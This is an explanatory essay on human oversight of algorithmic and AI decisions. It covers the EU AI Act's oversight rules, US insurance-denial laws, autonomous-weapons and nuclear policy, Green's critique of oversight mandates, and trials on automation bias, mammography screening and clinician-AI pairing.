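The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, welfare, policing and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement where it is deemed disproportionate.

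Article 14 mainly strengthens the overseer's power to intervene and does much less to help the overseer notice errors. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors lowered doctors' scores even after training on this problem. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on the companies that provide AI, and so neglecting the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A separate article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch.

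None of this applies yet. Legislators postponed the start in an amendment that received the member states' final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) attributes the delay partly to the standards bodies, which missed two deadlines for the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

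### Doctors who must decide insurance denials

Several American states have passed laws against automated refusals of medical care. Since January 2025, only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question may refuse, delay or change care in California on grounds of medical necessity. Software that insurers use to review medical necessity there must take account of the patient's own medical history. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

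Licensed doctors signed Cigna's refusals in an average of 1.2 seconds each, so a rule requiring only a doctor's decision would have changed nothing. Arizona's requirement of an individual review is better, but a regulator can enforce it only with records of which files the doctor opened and for how long.

### Weapons and nuclear launch

The AI Act doesn't cover military systems. The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and its latest published revision is from January 2023. It requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each attack. American officials have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that a commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on. The directive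 also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review many kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use.

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement isn't a treaty and has no means of verification. It also covers only the final decision, not the judging of warnings, which was Petrov's task. A leader in full control of the launch order could still act on a false warning. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 had gone further, promising a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision.

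Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, a majority wanted to start negotiating a binding agreement. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning on the last night. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by half past three. The final text commits governments to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

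An expert group will do this in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether the result is binding, according to Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward". That is generous, because any country can still block a binding agreement.

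Even a successful treaty would have to define the human control it protects. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control", which in this debate means real rather than nominal control. An officer with 20 seconds per target has nominal control, but governments haven't agreed how much more would be enough.

### Green's objection

Most of these rules assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines and argued that people usually cannot. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, which agencies can get round by having a person rubber-stamp the output. Fourteen stressed the official's discretion to override the algorithm, although people tend to override in ways that make decisions worse.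 The other seven required "meaningful" oversight without defining it. They suggested that overseers should understand the algorithm, but explanations can make people trust its output even when it is wrong.

Some official guidance also warns that a decision may count as solely automated if staff agree with the system too often. This rewards disagreement for its own sake. The bail judges who overrode their algorithm in 18% of cases would probably pass such a test, though most of them did worse than the algorithm would have.

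Green's more serious charge is that oversight rules make bad systems acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score in sentencing if they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because the score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to do so. He also describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The detective took the blame for a system that his superiors had chosen, which is roughly what Elish means by a crumple zone.

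Green would require institutions to justify a system before using it. An agency would first have to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision, and then that people can oversee it. The evidence would come from experiments, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the professionals concerned. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, just as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology before a department uses it. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring overrides. Green would rely mainly on the algorithm where it has proved trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

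Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can easily fail, but treat this as a design problem. They distinguish the radiologist who corrects a single report from the specialist who watches results over weeks and can have the software retrained, and from the compliance officer who can order retraining. Errors that nobody could spot in a single case may become obvious across a thousand cases. Their argument counts more against rules that rely on a single reviewer at a screen than against Green, whose institutional oversight would include much of the same work.

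The evidence has also become more mixed since 2022. Social workers with a risk score protected children better in a randomised trial, and radiologists were usually right when they disagreed with software that looks for blood clots. These results suggest that people can sometimes oversee algorithms well. But nobody could have predicted from the job descriptions that social workers would use their discretion well and bail judges would use it badly, which supports Green's demand for testing.

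A harder objection is that people go on suffering from the old system's mistakes while an agency gathers evidence and seeks approval. Existing human decision-makers never had to pass such a test. If a new system would prevent 20 deaths a year, a two-year review leads to 40 avoidable deaths. A randomised trial reduces this harm, because some people get the new system while researchers find out whether it works. It is less clear that elected councillors would recognise a bad system from an agency's report, though they would have weeks to read it.

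### Two readers for the riskiest mammograms

The Swedish mammography trial is a good example of the evidence Green wants, because it compared whole arrangements on real patients. In the AI-supported group, software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

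| | AI-supported screening | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with about the same rate of false alarms. The arrangement changes the first step, noticing, by directing the second reader's attention to where a cancer is most likely to be.

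The higher share of cancers found at screening is hard to interpret. The two groups were random samples of the same population, so they should have had about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in one and 355 in the other. Most of the 65 extra cancers would presumably have turned up later, and finding them early may help, but some may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone. The cancers diagnosed between screenings are a clearer measure, because they include those that the radiologists had missed, but the difference of 11 between the groups could easily be due to chance.

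The trial is therefore very good evidence that radiologists can do far less reading without missing a larger number of dangerous cancers, and weaker evidence that they miss fewer. It took place in one region with one company's software, and its results don't show how much of the effect came from the sorting and how much from the marks.

### When people and AI do better together

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

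Two of their examples show why. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In a test of identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Across the experiments, the combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who know the task well can probably tell which of the AI's answers to reject. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no reliable difference, which is discouraging for rules that rely on overseers understanding the output.

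This is strong evidence about typical pairings in experiments, but those experiments date from 2020 to 2023. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so more real pairings now resemble the hotel review example. The analysis also compared performance scores, which may not reflect a hospital's priorities, such as accepting a few more false alarms to avoid missing a cancer.

Later work suggests that much depends on how human and machine judgements are combined. In 2025 Nikolas Zöller and colleagues took more than 2,000 written medical cases that doctors had already diagnosed, and had five language models diagnose them too. A formula then merged the lists of diagnoses. Groups that mixed doctors and models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models made different mistakes. Nobody had to decide whether to believe a machine, so automation bias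 couldn't arise. However, the study used written cases and past answers, so it doesn't show how the method would work on a ward.

### Doctors with a language model, and the model alone

Several studies have followed the 2024 trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who were using it. In 2025 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors cases in which they had to decide how to treat and manage a patient, where there is often no single right answer. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, but took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it.

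In another 2025 trial, with 70 clinicians, the model and the clinician diagnosed the case separately, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who worked this way scored 82–85%, compared with 75% for those using ordinary resources and 90% for the model alone. The summary strengthens the second link, judging whether an output is wrong, by showing the clinician where the two diagnoses differ.

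Together, these trials are fairly good evidence that a model helps doctors with written cases, and that doctors add little or nothing to the model's score. They are weak evidence for removing the doctor, because somebody had already examined the patient and selected the facts to include in each case. The models tested are also several generations old.

In a study at 15 clinics in Nairobi, the roles were reversed: clinicians worked as usual while software from OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health checked their notes and interrupted only if it detected a possible mistake. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, as judged by doctors who reviewed the records. Unlike the other trials, this study involved real patients, but the companies that built the tool helped run it, and it found no clear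 difference in how patients fared afterwards.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Reviewing everything is slow and tedious. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

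Alternatively, the software can decide the cases it is sure of and pass the rest to a reviewer. The override formula shows how much this could help. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of 10,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects half of the errors she sees but wrongly changes 2% of the right answers. She reviews only the 20% of cases the system is least certain about.

| Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
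|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 500 | 250 | 190 | +60 |
| 2,000, if they contain 80% of the errors | 400 | 200 | 32 | +168 |
| 2,000, if certainty is no guide to errors | 100 | 50 | 38 | +12 |

Good sorting lets her add nearly three times as much accuracy with a fifth of the work, mainly because she has fewer chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. She may also notice more, since people miss fewer targets when targets are common. But cases that are hard for the software may be hard for her too, and no person sees the 100 errors that the system rated with high confidence.

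In 2022, Christian Leibig and colleagues used past German mammograms to test dividing cases between software and radiologists. The software was less accurate than the radiologists when it decided every case. In the divided arrangement, it decided only the cases where its confidence was high, about 63% of the total, and the radiologists' original readings decided the rest. This combination found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the radiologists alone. In an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, seeing an AI's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. The researchers concluded that a hospital should usually give a case to either the AI or a radiologist, not both.

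The evidence is promising but mostly retrospective. In real use, radiologists would know that they received only the cases that were difficult for the software, and they might read them differently. Hospitals would also need to check a random sample of the software's high-confidence decisions, because errors in those would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Software can withhold its answer until the reviewer has recorded her own, which makes a disagreement harder to overlook. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These people followed wrong advice less often than those who immediately saw the advice with an explanation, but they liked these designs less.

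Having people answer before they see the machine's advice has clear limits. Participants in the simulated drone war did this, and most still reversed their answer when a robot giving random advice disagreed. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who recorded provisional findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they were no better at telling good advice from bad. In the trial with 70 clinicians, whether the clinician or the model went first made no significant difference.

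The order seems more useful when software checks for what the person has missed. In a German study of 463,094 women by Nora Eisemann and colleagues (2025), radiologists could read mammograms with software that included a "safety net", an alert that prompted a second look when a radiologist marked a scan as normal but the software rated it highly suspicious. The alert appeared about 4,000 times and led radiologists to find 204 cancers. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so this comparison is less reliable than the Swedish one. But a radiologist had already marked the scans showing those 204 cancers as normal, so the alert almost certainly helped to find them.

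### Planting known errors

Airports have long tested baggage screeners by inserting a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. The screener learns afterwards that it was a test. An organisation could test the people who review an AI system's output by planting errors in it, as long as somebody removes each planted error before it affects anyone.

Planting errors makes them less rare for reviewers. If a reviewer would normally meet one error in ten working days, planting one a day would raise that to 11. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of searching with common targets and feedback helped people keep finding targets after they became rare again. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who had met a few of the adviser's failures in training later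 checked its advice more thoroughly, although some still followed it when it was wrong.

These are small laboratory studies, and there is little direct evidence from people who oversee AI. Planting errors is more certain to be useful for measuring how many errors reviewers catch. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, her true rate is probably between 67% and 89%, which is more than most hospitals or armies know about their overseers. This estimate applies to real errors only if the planted ones resemble them. She should also get cases known to be correct, since otherwise she could score 100% by rejecting everything.

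### Accountability for accuracy

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested in 2000 whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions. The experimenters told some of them they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Making students accountable for responding quickly did not reduce these errors.

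Accountability worked in this experiment by making people check, so it acts on the first two links of the chain. It can't help a reviewer who has no other evidence to check against. It may also do less for professionals. In an earlier study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 25 airline pilots made about as many errors whether or not the experimenters held them accountable. The pilots who said they felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

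The evidence is therefore modest, and a general warning that reviewers will be held accountable for mistakes is unlikely to help much. What they are held accountable for seems to matter more. An insurer could have a second doctor re-read a random sample of each reviewer's approvals and denials, and assess the reviewer on how many were right instead of how many she completed per hour.
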